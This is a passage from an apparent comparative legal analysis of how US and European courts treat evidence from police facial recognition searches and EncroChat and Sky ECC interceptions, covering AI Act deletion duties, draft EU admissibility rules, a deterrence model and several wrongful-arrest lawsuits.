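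Deletion is also difficult if the arresting officers' report mentions the alert. Keeping the mention preserves part of the result, but removing it means the report no longer explains why the officers stopped the traveller.

Deletion may also hurt the defence. A lawyer arguing that the software was unreliable would want the score and any false alerts from the same evening, but police must destroy both, probably before she has read the file. The Law Enforcement Directive lets police restrict access to data instead of erasing it when they need to keep it as evidence. The AI Act has no such exception for a refused live search. Police must still notify the data protection authority of each use, but without sensitive operational details.

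### Whether the arrest and the pistol survive

Whatever the judge decides on Tuesday, the Act forbids basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. An arrest surely counts as such a decision. The officers in the example probably complied, because they compared the man with a photograph, checked his papers and already suspected him of murder. Arresting him on the alert alone would have broken the Act even if the judge had approved the search.

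The wording weighs against treating the arrest and the pistol as "results" that must also go, since Recital 35 treats results and outputs as kinds of data, and police cannot delete a pistol. But if police must delete only the data, the penalty is light. They lose an alert they no longer need and keep the arrest it led to, so an officer who expects a refusal has some reason to search before requesting authorisation. The Court of Justice could respond by reading the duty more broadly, but it would probably be cautious, since in the EncroChat case it left such consequences mainly to national law.

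National rules therefore decide what happens to the pistol. The "comment effectively" test from the EncroChat case gives the accused little help, because he can have the pistol examined and dispute whose it was. The principle of equivalence may help him more. If a country's courts exclude what police find through an urgent phone tap that a judge later refuses to approve, they cannot admit what police find through an urgent face search that is later refused authorisation.

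German judges would weigh the breach against the murder charge, and would probably admit the pistol unless the officers had only pretended the case was urgent. Article 191 of Italy's Code of Criminal Procedure is stricter on its face, since it bars evidence that the authorities acquired in breach of a statutory prohibition. But Italian courts have long admitted weapons and drugs from unlawful searches, reasoning that police must seize such items however they find them. They too would probably admit the pistol, even though the alert itself would have to be deleted.

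### What applies in December 2026

The bans in Article 5, including the conditions for live use, have applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for searches after the event do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The annotated text of *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date. Until then, the 48-hour rule and its deletion duty bind nobody unless a member state has adopted similar rules.

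Italy is the clearest example of a state that permits live facial recognition. Brussels warned that the government's first draft decree conflicted with the AI Act, according to *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026). The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August 2026. It requires both a prosecutor and a judge to check each use, bars a permanent biometric archive, and requires police to delete images after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The final version also gave the privacy authority a larger role and narrowed the use of facial recognition after a crime (Vinciguerra, *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie*, 2026). *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that the system was in operation.

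The seven-day limit protects passers-by, but it also leaves a defendant's lawyer at most a week to ask for the images, even when the judge approved the search.

Germany has been moving in the same direction. In July 2026 the Bundestag's interior committee approved a bill that would let the federal police use AI for real-time surveillance, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. The bill still needed a final debate in parliament, so the powers had not yet been granted, despite the headline.

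Courts have had little chance to apply the deletion duties. None can have enforced Article 26(10) yet, and Italian police had been using live recognition for only two months by early December. About a year after the Article 5 bans took effect, no regulator had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### A face match without a legal basis in Vienna

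Despite the delay, the Law Enforcement Directive already restricts how police may search recorded images. Austria's data protection authority relied on the national law implementing the directive in a decision of 22 July 2026 (reproduced in JUSLINE, 2026).

On 27 March 2023 police in Vienna arrested a man at a protest against a gas industry conference, on suspicion of resisting the authorities and taking part in collective violence. He would not give his name, so they photographed him. On 5 April they compared the photograph with the national police identification database using a program called FaceVACS-DBScan, which ranked a picture of him first, with a score of 91.15%. Police questioned him as a suspect in June, and prosecutors dropped the case the following February. He learned of the search only in April 2024, when he asked the police what data they held on him.

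The police relied on section 75 of the Security Police Act, which lets them process the data in that database. The authority held that, because biometric data is especially sensitive, a search must be strictly necessary and the statute itself must contain effective safeguards. The police had referred to internal procedures without explaining what they were. The authority concluded that the search had no legal basis and had violated the man's right to data protection.

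epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by the digital-rights group that represented him, argues that every police face match since 2020 that relied only on this law was unlawful. The authority decided on one search, but its reasoning concerns the statute, so the group is probably right. It also cites an Austrian man who spent two months in prison after facial recognition software wrongly identified him as the head of a criminal organisation.

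The AI Act might not have required authorisation for the Vienna search, since police were trying to identify a man they already suspected. Article 26(10) leaves the directive's requirements in place, so a search that needs no authorisation under the Act can still be illegal.

The authority did not have to rule on evidence because there was no trial. In a pending case, the defence could point out that the authority found a breach of a constitutional right, the kind of breach that Austria's Constitutional Court made decisive for foreign chat logs in October. It is unclear whether Austrian criminal judges will apply that test to evidence from their own police. If a match served only as a lead, they would have little to exclude.

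### Clearview and the ban on scraping

The problem with Clearview is how it built its database. Researchers at the Bundestag (2025), Germany's parliament, note that European data protection authorities consider the mass collection of faces by Clearview and its competitor PimEyes unlawful. They add that German police may compare wanted pictures only with police databases. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million.

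Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act now also bans the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or of CCTV footage. The ban may not cover a detective who searches the finished database, because he scrapes nothing himself and so, on a narrow reading, does not use a system that creates or expands one. A defence lawyer could answer that Clearview's scraper and search engine form a single system, so everyone who searches the database uses the whole system. The narrow reading fits the words better, but the detective would still need a legal basis under the Law Enforcement Directive, and the Vienna decision suggests that a general power to handle police data would not be enough.

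The Act does not require police to delete results because they searched an unlawful database. The duty arises only when authorisation is refused, and a detective trying to identify an unknown suspect needs no authorisation. A defendant whom police found through Clearview is therefore worse placed than the man at the station. He would have to rely on the directive and national exclusion rules, and the prosecution would reply that the match was only a lead. American defendants must show that police violated their own rights, and he has an advantage over many of them on this point because the database contained his own face.

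European police could also receive a Clearview result without running the search themselves. The Act does not apply to authorities outside the EU that use AI while cooperating with European police under an international agreement, if their country offers adequate safeguards. An American agency could search its own Clearview account and send a name to Germany. German judges would then face much the same problem as with EncroChat, because foreign police would have run a search that German police could not.

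## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table covers the criminal cases in which a court has ruled, or will soon rule, on evidence from a disputed search or on the records behind it.

| Case | Fault in the authorisation | Test | Result for the evidence | Final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tolbert*, Ohio | Affidavit presented a face match as an identification and left out the software | *Franks*: knowing or reckless falsehood, then whether the rest shows probable cause | Trial judge excluded the gun and clothes, twice | No, second appeal pending |
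| *Chatrie*, US federal courts | Broad geofence warrant; officers chose whom to follow further | Good faith | Admitted | No, back before the Fourth Circuit |
| *Church*, Virginia | No warrant for licence-plate records | Whether the lookup was a search | Appeal court allowed a statement that the trial judge had excluded | Appeal court ruled in 2025 |
| *Kyle*, federal court in Oklahoma | No warrant for a month of plate records | Whether the lookup was a search | Excluded | No appeal ruling yet |
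| *Miles*, New Jersey | None found | What a fair trial requires the State to disclose | No exclusion; State must disclose basic information | Yes on disclosure; remedy for missing records open |
| *Zuhdi A.*, New York | Fire marshal ran a search that police policy restricted | Speedy-trial limit | Judge dismissed the charge without ruling on the evidence | Dismissed in June 2025 |
| EncroChat, England | Defence said the warrant was the wrong kind | Whether the phones were storing the messages | Admitted | Yes on this point; human rights claims remain |
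| EncroChat, Germany | No German judge approved the capture; Berlin judges found no valid notice from France | German balancing test, with the EU's "comment effectively" test as a minimum | Admitted | BGH's position is settled; a retrial is due in Berlin |
| Sky ECC, Catanzaro | No court would review the French interception | Whether the defendants had a remedy in either country | Excluded | No |
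| Foreign chat logs, Austria | Applicants objected to how foreign police collected the chats | Whether the operation breached fundamental rights | None yet | No, the Supreme Court must apply the test |
| *Prudniez*, Court of Justice | France gives defendants abroad no way to challenge the interception | Right to an effective remedy | None yet | No |

The table omits the challenges to police cameras in South Wales and London, and the Vienna data protection case, because no prosecutor offered evidence in them.

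### A forbidden face search and a gun

Suppose a camera outside a bar films a man shooting somebody. Police rules allow the detective to compare the gunman's face only with arrest photographs. She instead uses a program that searches pictures from the open web, and it returns the name of a man who lives two streets away. In her warrant application, she explains that facial recognition produced the name and that a witness described a man of the same build, but she does not mention that the rules forbade the search. The judge issues the warrant, and officers find a gun that a laboratory links to the shooting.

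An Ohio court would probably admit the gun. In felony cases the state constitution gives the same protection as the Fourth Amendment, so a breach of police rules is not enough to exclude evidence. Under the Ohio Court of Appeals' tests in *Tolbert*, the detective's omission matters only if she meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about it, and if the missing fact would have defeated probable cause. That fact would not have defeated probable cause, because the police rules are irrelevant to where the gun was. The defence would have a stronger argument that a web match and a rough description never amounted to probable cause, but reviewing courts defer to the issuing judge on that question. If the detective had written that an agency had "identified" the man, the outcome would depend on her state of mind, as in *Tolbert*.

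A federal court would very probably admit it too. If the match was too weak to justify a warrant, prosecutors could rely on the good-faith exception, since the detective disclosed her method, as the officers in *Chatrie* did. After *Chatrie*, the defence could argue that looking for a face among billions of web pictures is itself a search that requires a warrant. It is unclear whether any court would accept that argument. If one did, the good-faith exception might not help prosecutors, because the detective ran the face search before she had a warrant.

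New Jersey is the hardest American system to predict. Its Supreme Court rejected the good-faith exception in *State v. Novembrino* (1987), so the detective's honesty would not make the gun admissible if the warrant lacked probable cause. Admission would depend on whether a match, a nearby address and a similar build amounted to probable cause, and any answer to that is a guess. The defence would also know more than elsewhere, since *Miles* would normally entitle it to the software's error rates and the other faces it returned.

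An English judge would almost certainly admit the gun, because the defendant could have it examined and dispute that it was his. The defence could stress that the detective knowingly broke the rules, but her breach would have little effect on the fairness of the trial, which is what section 78 is about.

In Germany the search would break the law as well as an internal rule, because police there may compare wanted pictures only with police databases. A court might refuse to use the match. It would probably still admit the gun, because German courts rarely exclude what police find by following up a lead, and they would weigh the seriousness of a shooting against the breach. The outcome is less certain if the unit routinely ran forbidden searches. The Federal Constitutional Court requires exclusion when officials disregard basic safeguards in a planned or systematic way, but it is unclear whether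 that would extend to the gun.

Finally, suppose the detective works in an EU member state whose law permits such searches, so she has broken only the police's own rules. The AI Act would probably not affect whether the gun remained in evidence. National law would determine that. The Act's authorisation rule for recorded images does not apply until December 2027, and even then she would not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a suspect from footage of the crime. If police already suspected the man, she would need it, and if the authority refused, she would have to delete the match. A trial judge might then have to assess a warrant after police had deleted the main evidence for it. We can only guess how courts would deal with that.

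### What best explains the results

Whether the output is used as proof or as a lead determines what the parties argue about more than who wins. EncroChat defendants challenge the capture of the messages, while defendants found through a face match challenge the warrant. Prosecutors can still lose evidence found through a lead. In *Tolbert*, they have so far been unable to use the gun as evidence because of how a detective presented the lead. German courts admit EncroChat messages despite the disputed capture, even when there is little other evidence.

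Misleading a judge is the clearest ground for excluding evidence in the United States. It distinguishes *Tolbert* from *Chatrie*, where the magistrate knew the method. It cannot explain *Kyle*, because the deputy never went to a judge.

Courts differ on how the importance of the evidence affects whether it is admitted. Importance favours exclusion under the Court of Justice's "comment effectively" test and admission under the German balancing test. It is not a factor in the *Franks* test, and the Ohio judge excluded evidence that prosecutors said they needed for a conviction.

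Supporting evidence tends to let a prosecution continue without making the disputed item admissible. The vote-buying charge in the Catanzaro trial survived without the chats, and the Minnesota case against Archambault continued on an independent tip after the judge excluded the face match. The BGH went further and treated confessions as a reason to trust the EncroChat messages themselves. Cleveland police also had support for their face match, from cameras outside the apartment building, but so far this has not made the gun admissible because the judge who signed the warrant did not know about the match.

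The lack of any court that could review the collection explains the Catanzaro exclusion. The BGH, however, admits the messages even though German courts may not examine the French hack and French courts turn away defendants from abroad. EU law may yet change the German position. *Gavanozov II* (2021) concerned a Bulgarian investigation order for searches and a witness hearing, which Bulgarian law gave no means of contesting. Allegrezza (2025), in *The European Investigation Order and the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, explains that Article 14 of the EIO directive does not by itself require remedies beyond those in a similar domestic case. The Court of Justice nevertheless held that Article 14, read with Article 47 of the Charter, requires a state to offer a remedy against the issuing of such an order. Under Article 6, also read with Article 47, the state's authorities may not issue the order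 while that remedy is missing. This weakens Sweden's argument in *Prudniez* that France need not create a remedy it lacks in domestic cases. But *Gavanozov II* concerned remedies in the state that issued the order, while the defendant in *Prudniez* needs one in the state that executed it.

The best single explanation for the different outcomes is whether an independent body that knew the relevant facts had checked the search, or still could. There was no such check in the three cases where an exclusion now stands. The Cleveland judge did not know about the software, the Oklahoma deputy did not ask a judge, and the Catanzaro defendants could not find a court willing to review the interception. By contrast, a magistrate had read a description of the method in *Chatrie*, and a court in Lille had authorised the EncroChat capture. The exceptions are the licence-plate cases in Virginia and Alabama,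 where courts admitted records that no judge had approved, because they held that no search had taken place.

The Court of Justice has also required a prior check when one state asks another for evidence. In *HP*, a Bulgarian prosecutor asked four countries for phone traffic and location data that only a judge could order in Bulgaria. Allegrezza reports that the Court held that the prosecutor had no power to ask, and that another state's agreement to carry out the request could not make up for the missing approval. According to Eurojust's *Case-law by the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2025), the Court held in July 2025 that a Latvian anti-corruption office could request searches in Germany because a judge had authorised them and a prosecutor had validated the order. These rulings settle who may issue an order, but mainly leave national law to determine what happens to evidence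 obtained under a defective one.

Trial judges made every exclusion in the table, and no appeal court has upheld one. The Berlin exclusions and the one in *Church* were overturned on appeal. This may change, because prosecutors appeal rulings that go against them and several cases are still open. The European Criminal Bar Association, which represents defence lawyers, considers exclusion in Germany "extremely rare" and adds that courts often settle objections only at the highest level (ECBA's *Harmonisation of Rules on Digital Evidence*).

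### The draft directive on admissibility

National rules on foreign evidence differ more than the cases show. Some EU states exclude evidence for breaches of purely formal rules, while others balance interests even after a human rights violation, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and the Council* (2023). Some require foreign evidence to meet their own standards, some accept it if police followed the law where they gathered it, and some do not check at all, which lawyers call non-inquiry.

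EU leaders declared at Tampere in 1999 that evidence lawfully gathered in one state should be admissible in the others. The EU treaties now allow minimum rules on the subject, but the EU has adopted none. The institute, an independent body of lawyers, drafted a directive that would set such rules, with the Commission as an observer.

Under the draft, a trial court would generally admit evidence from another state if police there had followed local law, unless using it would violate the fundamental constitutional principles of the court's own state. The court would have to verify that police had complied, and the defence would get the means to check. Evidence obtained by torture or entrapment would always be inadmissible. The draft also sets forensic standards for electronic evidence and would give the defence access to technical expertise, including machine-learning tools.

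The draft would end the practice of admitting foreign data without asking how police obtained it. It would also cover evidence from joint investigation teams, which the EIO directive leaves out, so it could help the Dutch Sky ECC defendants. It might do less for EncroChat users, because it leaves data that police gather outside their own territory to the rules of the state holding the trial, and French police took EncroChat messages from phones in Germany. It also excludes evidence gathered by private persons, so it might not reach Clearview's scraped photographs.

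The consequence of a breach is less clear. *Mutual Admissibility of Evidence and Electronic Evidence in the EU*, an article in eucrim defending the draft, calls compliance with local law a requirement for admissibility. But it adds that the draft does not exclude all evidence that fails to comply. After an ordinary breach, such as a missing notification, courts in Berlin and Catanzaro could still reach different outcomes.

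### Why member states resist common rules

Governments object that EU rules would interfere with criminal justice, an area they consider close to their sovereignty, and upset the internal balance of their systems. They also say that limits on coercive police powers reflect national ideas of proportionality. A practical objection is that a trial judge does not know foreign law and cannot tell whether foreign police complied with it.

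The article in eucrim answers that the draft adds no exclusion rules beyond those European courts and national codes already recognise. Most states have no precise rules on gathering electronic evidence, so common rules would replace few existing ones. A judge unsure of foreign law could ask a lawyer from that country for an opinion, or require the police to describe in detail what they did.

The first answer reassures governments but weakens the case for legislating. The drafters concede that the added value might look "meagre", though they expect a directive to strengthen compliance and let the Court of Justice develop a uniform interpretation. The suggestion about foreign lawyers is sensible for an ordinary house search, but it would be of little help to a German judge dealing with EncroChat, because the technique is a French defence secret.

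*Admissibility of Evidence in EPPO Proceedings* is about the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. It argues that the lack of common rules is much less worrying than it seems, because the treaties, the Charter and the Court of Justice allow national practice to converge sufficiently. That is hard to accept for encrypted phones, at least until the Court decides *Prudniez*, because courts have ruled in opposite ways on bulk data from France.

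### The Commission's proposal of June 2026

The Commission has not taken up the institute's draft. The final report of its 2025 forum on the future of EU criminal justice suggested exploring only non-binding action on the admissibility of evidence, according to eucrim's *Report of the High-Level Forum on the Future of EU Criminal Justice*. Defence lawyers want the EU to go further. The ECBA's cybercrime group has proposed work on minimum rules, and the European bar council's plan, described in *Justice Systems Built on Confidence*, covers excluding unlawfully obtained evidence.

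On 23 June 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the EIO directive. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains no general rule on admissibility, but it addresses the problem in *Prudniez*. When a state hands over evidence it already holds, the proposal would let people adversely affected challenge in that state how its police collected the evidence. A German defendant could then challenge the collection of Sky ECC data in a French court.

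The remedy would have to be "equivalent to those available in a similar domestic case", which leaves open which French defendant is the right comparison. The proposal would require the trial state to take account of a successful challenge to the recognition or execution of the order, but it does not mention a ruling that the original collection was unlawful. Unless legislators cover such rulings, a German court could argue that its own balancing test still applies.

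Another new rule comes closer to excluding evidence. For urgent measures such as phone taps, a state could start carrying out another state's request before deciding whether to accept it. If it then refused, it would have to stop, and the authorities could use what they had gathered only if they needed it to avert a grave and imminent danger to the public. The AI Act goes further and requires police to delete the data if authorisation for a face search is refused. Neither text settles whether police may keep a gun they found before the refusal.

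The proposal would also create a procedure for asking another state's consent to use informally exchanged police information as evidence, such as the information France "spontaneously" handed to Italy. Evidence gathered within joint investigation teams would remain outside the directive, so Dutch defendants would still need another route to a French court. The European Parliament and the Council must now examine the proposal before it can become law, according to the European Judicial Network's *Revision of the Eurojust Regulation and EIO Directive proposed* (2026).

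## How uncertain admissibility changes what police, vendors and lawmakers do

A detective who wants to run a face search can't wait for the Ohio Court of Appeals or the EU Court of Justice to settle the law. She has to guess how a judge will see the search a year or more later, and that guess may affect how carefully she seeks authorisation. Legal scholars and economists have modelled the same problem for railways and polluters. They predict that uncertainty can make people more or less careful than the law requires, depending on what they stand to lose and how much extra care reduces the risk.

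### Why uncertainty can push either way

American courts justify exclusion mainly as a deterrent, and they limit it on the same grounds. Pizzi (2013) describes how the Supreme Court weighs deterrence when deciding whether to extend exclusion to a new setting or make an exception for a certain type of error. In *Calandra v. United States*, the Court refused to let a grand jury witness avoid questions about illegally seized evidence because it thought the added deterrence was speculative and the harm to the grand jury's work substantial.

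Such rulings depend on an assumption about how police respond to the prospect of losing evidence. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) provides a standard model of behaviour under vague rules. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, had already set out the mathematics.

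One of their examples is a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. Let x be the level of risk the railway chooses. A higher x brings the railway a benefit, B(x), and costs the farmers more, L(x). The best level for society, x\*, is the point where a little more risk gains the railway exactly what it costs the farmers. A court will set a legal limit, but the railway learns the limit only after it has chosen x. F(x) is the probability that its choice turns out to be over the limit, in which case it pays for all the damage. Its expected profit is therefore B(x) − F(x)L(x). If it starts at x\* and takes slightly more risk, its profit changes at the rate

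[1 − F(x\*)] · L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) · L(x\*)

where the dash marks how fast a quantity rises with x. If the result is positive, the railway gains by taking more risk than it should. If it is negative, the railway gains by being more careful than it should.

The term before the minus sign comes from the chance that the railway pays nothing. Because the railway bears only part of the extra harm, it has an incentive to take too little care. The term after the minus sign has the opposite effect, because each bit of extra risk also makes the railway more likely to pay for everything, including harm that lawful operation would have caused anyway. Calfee and Craswell show that this second effect disappears if courts make a violator pay only for the harm above the legal limit, so that uncertainty leads only to too little care.

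Exclusion is closer to another rule in the paper, a fixed fine that is the same for every violation. The prosecution loses the pistol whether the breach was minor or serious. Under a fixed fine, an extra precaution is worth the fine multiplied by how much the precaution reduces the chance of paying it. For police, the size of the loss depends on how much they need the evidence and very little on how far they intruded on anyone, so a homicide unit has a strong reason to be careful and a unit that rarely takes cases to trial has hardly any.

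*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises a model in which greater legal uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that firms that stray further from the law are more likely to face action. When police use tools covertly, straying further can instead make action less likely. An officer who conceals a facial recognition search strays further from the law than one who discloses a search but misjudges the law, yet is less likely to face a challenge.

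### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, a police unit uses a search tool in many similar cases. The staff time and delay needed for proper authorisation count as a loss of 2 points a case, and a lost case counts as a loss of 50. If officers skip authorisation, the unit loses 10% of its cases because judges exclude the evidence. If they obtain it, the unit still loses 2%, because judges sometimes find fault with careful work. If they hide the tool, the unit loses only 1%, because few defendants find out.

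| What officers do | Cost per case if courts exclude all defective evidence | Cost per case if the good-faith exception rescues three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain proper authorisation | 2 + (2% × 50) = 3 | 2 + (0.5% × 50) = 2.25 |
| Skip it openly | 10% × 50 = 5 | 2.5% × 50 = 1.25 |
| Hide the tool | 1% × 50 = 0.5 | 0.5 |

When courts exclude all defective evidence, police lose less by taking care than by being openly careless. The reverse is true once the good-faith exception saves more than half of the defective cases. Police lose least by hiding, whether the exception saves none of these cases or three-quarters of them. The exception doesn't change what they stand to lose by hiding, because it doesn't protect a warrant obtained by knowing or reckless falsehood.

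Hiding searches becomes less attractive if defendants discover more of them or if police face a larger penalty for each discovery. Without the exception, the unit would have to lose more than 6% of its cases because of hidden searches before care became the better choice. If the figure stayed at 1%, each discovery would have to carry a penalty of 300 units, six times the value of a lost case. Disclosure duties such as the one in *Miles* raise the chance of discovery, and lawsuits against officers raise the penalty.

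The model is simplified in treating the police as one body that is harmed when a case is lost. In practice, the detective may count the arrest as a success while the prosecutor and the victim's family bear the loss. Police also run searches to find fugitives or gather intelligence with no trial planned, and the exclusion of evidence does not affect them in those searches. Nobody knows the real percentages. A detective may overestimate her risk after hearing about one murder case collapsing, and will probably underestimate it if she never learns what happened to her evidence.

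The most serious omission is the harm of naming the wrong person. In the example, an innocent man's month in jail is not counted as a harm, since police lose no evidence. Care is worth more than the table suggests, because an officer who has to justify a match to a judge may notice that it is wrong.

### What studies of the exclusionary rule found

The 10% in the example is far higher than the losses researchers have measured. In 1979 the US General Accounting Office found that illegal searches accounted for 0.4% of the federal cases that prosecutors declined to take and about 0.7% of those dismissed after prosecution had begun. Studies of state and local courts found similarly low figures. If police lost even 0.7% of all their cases this way, they would lose 0.35 units through carelessness in the example, much less than the 2 units that care requires.

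Counting cases lost to exclusion cannot show whether the threat of exclusion deters police. A low figure may mean that exclusion is too rare to deter anyone, or that police already follow the rules because they fear it, so judges seldom have anything to exclude.

*Mapp v. Ohio* allows a better comparison, because in 1961 it required every state to exclude illegally obtained evidence. Until then, 24 states had admitted such evidence and 24 had excluded it. An economic analysis of the ruling predicted that crime would rise in the states that had to change, because officers would replace searches with methods they considered less effective, and the crime data supported the prediction. If that is right, exclusion does change what police do, with some harm to the public. But the evidence is indirect. Crime rose across the United States in the 1960s for many reasons, and crime rates don't show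 whether officers gave up only illegal searches or also some lawful ones, as Calfee and Craswell's prediction of excess care would imply.

When courts exclude evidence, officers may switch to a method that is just as intrusive but carries less legal risk. For example, police who find it troublesome to get warrants for phone records can look up licence plates instead, since most courts have not required a warrant for that.

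Deterrence also depends on what officers know. *Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule* (Heffernan and Lovely, 1991) examined how well officers understand search and seizure law and to what extent they do things they believe it forbids. Training can help officers who misunderstand the law, but those who knowingly break it will respond only to consequences.

All this research predates face searches, and it mostly concerned searches of homes, cars and pockets. People usually don't know when police run their photograph through a database, so they can't complain as they could if police had searched their home. Exclusion therefore probably deters covert software searches less than it deters illegal entry.

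### When disclosure costs more than silence

The *Washington Post* investigation that the ACLU cited in *Tolbert* found that police routinely kept their use of face searches from defendants. No investigation can calculate a reliable rate from that finding, because its count would miss the searches that police left out of their reports. The 1% in the example might be too high or too low.

Leaving facial recognition out of an affidavit has backfired on police at least once. After the Cleveland detective did so, the prosecution twice failed to keep the pistol in evidence. He might well have got the same warrant if he had disclosed the search, since the address supported the match. Hiding it gained the police little and may prevent a murder conviction.

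In other cases an honest application would probably have failed. In 2023 police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, accused Richard Dillon of trying to lure a child out of a fast-food restaurant, and arrested him. He said he had been over 300 miles away at the time. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the key evidence against his alibi was a face match. He was later cleared, and in June 2026 he sued. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application relied on a misidentification by unreliable software and on a photo lineup tainted by the false match, and that it left out evidence in his favour. No trial has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, a full application would have shown how little evidence the police had.

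In an Arizona case from November 2026, an officer used an AI tool to help write his report on a drink-driving arrest, and the report disclosed this. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the judge did not find probable cause after learning about the tool and released the suspect. The tool helped write the report and was not used to search for anyone, so the case is a poor guide to whether courts would admit a face match. But an officer who hears about it may draw the wrong lesson, that the disclosure lost the case. He could then write his own reports, as the judge would presumably prefer, or leave out the disclosure.

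The remedy is to avoid penalising police for disclosing their use of software when the underlying work is sound. If judges reject applications merely because software appears in them, officers will have less reason to mention it. A judge who learns of a face match could instead ask what else the police have, as the Minnesota judge did in *Archambault* when he set aside the match and relied on an independent tip.

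### Lead-only policies and vendors' warnings

Many police departments tell officers to treat a face match as a lead and to investigate further. This policy protects suspects if officers follow it. It also suits the prosecution, because courts rarely test the reliability of a match that never goes before a jury. Police and vendors who are unsure whether judges would admit a match as proof therefore have a reason to keep it out of court, whatever its quality.

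In several of the known wrongful arrests, the officer had or knew of a rule requiring corroboration of a match and made the arrest anyway. Jason Killinger's case in Reno, Nevada, is the clearest, because the arresting officer has admitted it. A casino's facial recognition system had matched Killinger to somebody else. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the amended complaint says the officer testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on such a match required corroboration, that he had none, and that the arrest should never have happened. In Heffernan and Lovely's terms, it is not obvious that more training on the rule would have helped, though an officer's account years later may not reflect what he understood that night.

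Vendors have a different incentive, because they don't lose a case when a judge excludes evidence and can add a warning at almost no cost. Clearview, for example, prints on its results that they are only leads. A facial recognition contract in Cleveland warns users that the product cannot be guaranteed, and Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports that this warning has become a frequent target in defence motions.

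The warning thus protects the vendor and helps defence lawyers, because an officer who received it will find it harder to claim that he trusted the match in good faith. Calfee and Craswell's analysis would predict something like this if each party responds to its own legal risk. Vendors have good reason to write careful disclaimers but much less reason to pay for tests of how the software performs on blurred street footage, since few courts will ask about it. *Miles* could change this a little in New Jersey, where the defence can now normally get published error rates. A police department that had to hand over poor test results in every case might choose a different supplier.

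### Corroboration rules and the Detroit settlement

A corroboration rule forbids police to arrest or search on a match alone. A written rule reduces the uncertainty about admissibility, because an officer who breaks it can't easily claim that the law was unclear, and the good-faith exception depends on that claim.

The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers a policy text under the state's statute on police use of facial recognition. Under that text, facial recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Jones (2026) surveys the state laws in *The Face of Criminality*. Some require probable cause before police may use the software at all, and others restrict it to serious or violent crimes. Jones argues for a special warrant for face searches.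 A judge would then have to approve a search before the software produced a name for officers to confirm, though this would also slow routine searches.

How well these rules work depends on the corroboration they require. A photo lineup is the easiest kind to obtain, but it adds little if facial recognition software has already selected a lookalike, as the New Jersey judges recognised in *Arteaga*. Dillon's complaint describes the same problem.

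Detroit agreed to limit police use of face recognition in a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams. Police had arrested him in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on a shop's video, and he sued with the ACLU's help. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would not make arrests based solely on face matches, or on a lineup that directly followed a match without independent evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The department also agreed to train officers on the technology's weaknesses and to audit earlier cases in which it had used face searches to get arrest warrants. A federal court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years.

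The settlement is more precise than most statutes because the lawyers who drafted it knew how one arrest had gone wrong. But it binds only one department, its enforcement period ends in 2028, and a defendant cannot have evidence excluded merely because an officer ignored it.

Fargo, North Dakota, changed its rules after a similar mistake, with less obvious success. Police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating bank thefts, ran the photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo detectives received the result and obtained a warrant, and US Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent nearly six months in custody before her lawyers produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time, according to *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*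 (Agraz, 2026).

Fargo's police chief at the time admitted errors and issued a directive on face searches. Supervisors must now approve them, only state or federal intelligence centres may run them, and detectives may not rely on another local department's system. As Agraz describes it, the directive does not require more evidence before an arrest. According to West Fargo, the state intelligence centre had also named Lipps as a possible match, so sending every search there might not have protected her. West Fargo had the same match as Fargo but never sought charges because it thought the evidence was insufficient.

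### Suing the detective in Osorio v. Kilmer

The Kentucky suit over a cheque fraud arrest tests whether personal liability can achieve what excluding evidence cannot. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes the events according to the suit. On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what police suspected was a forged Texas driving licence. The teller refused and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photo of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. Kilmer concluded that the suspect was Osorio. The suit does not explain why he chose Osorio over the other man, but it alleges that he ignored obvious differences in hair, head shape and features and did nothing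 more to confirm the match.

According to Osorio, the department's policy allowed officers to use a match only as a lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He also claimed qualified immunity, which in US law protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established, and argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

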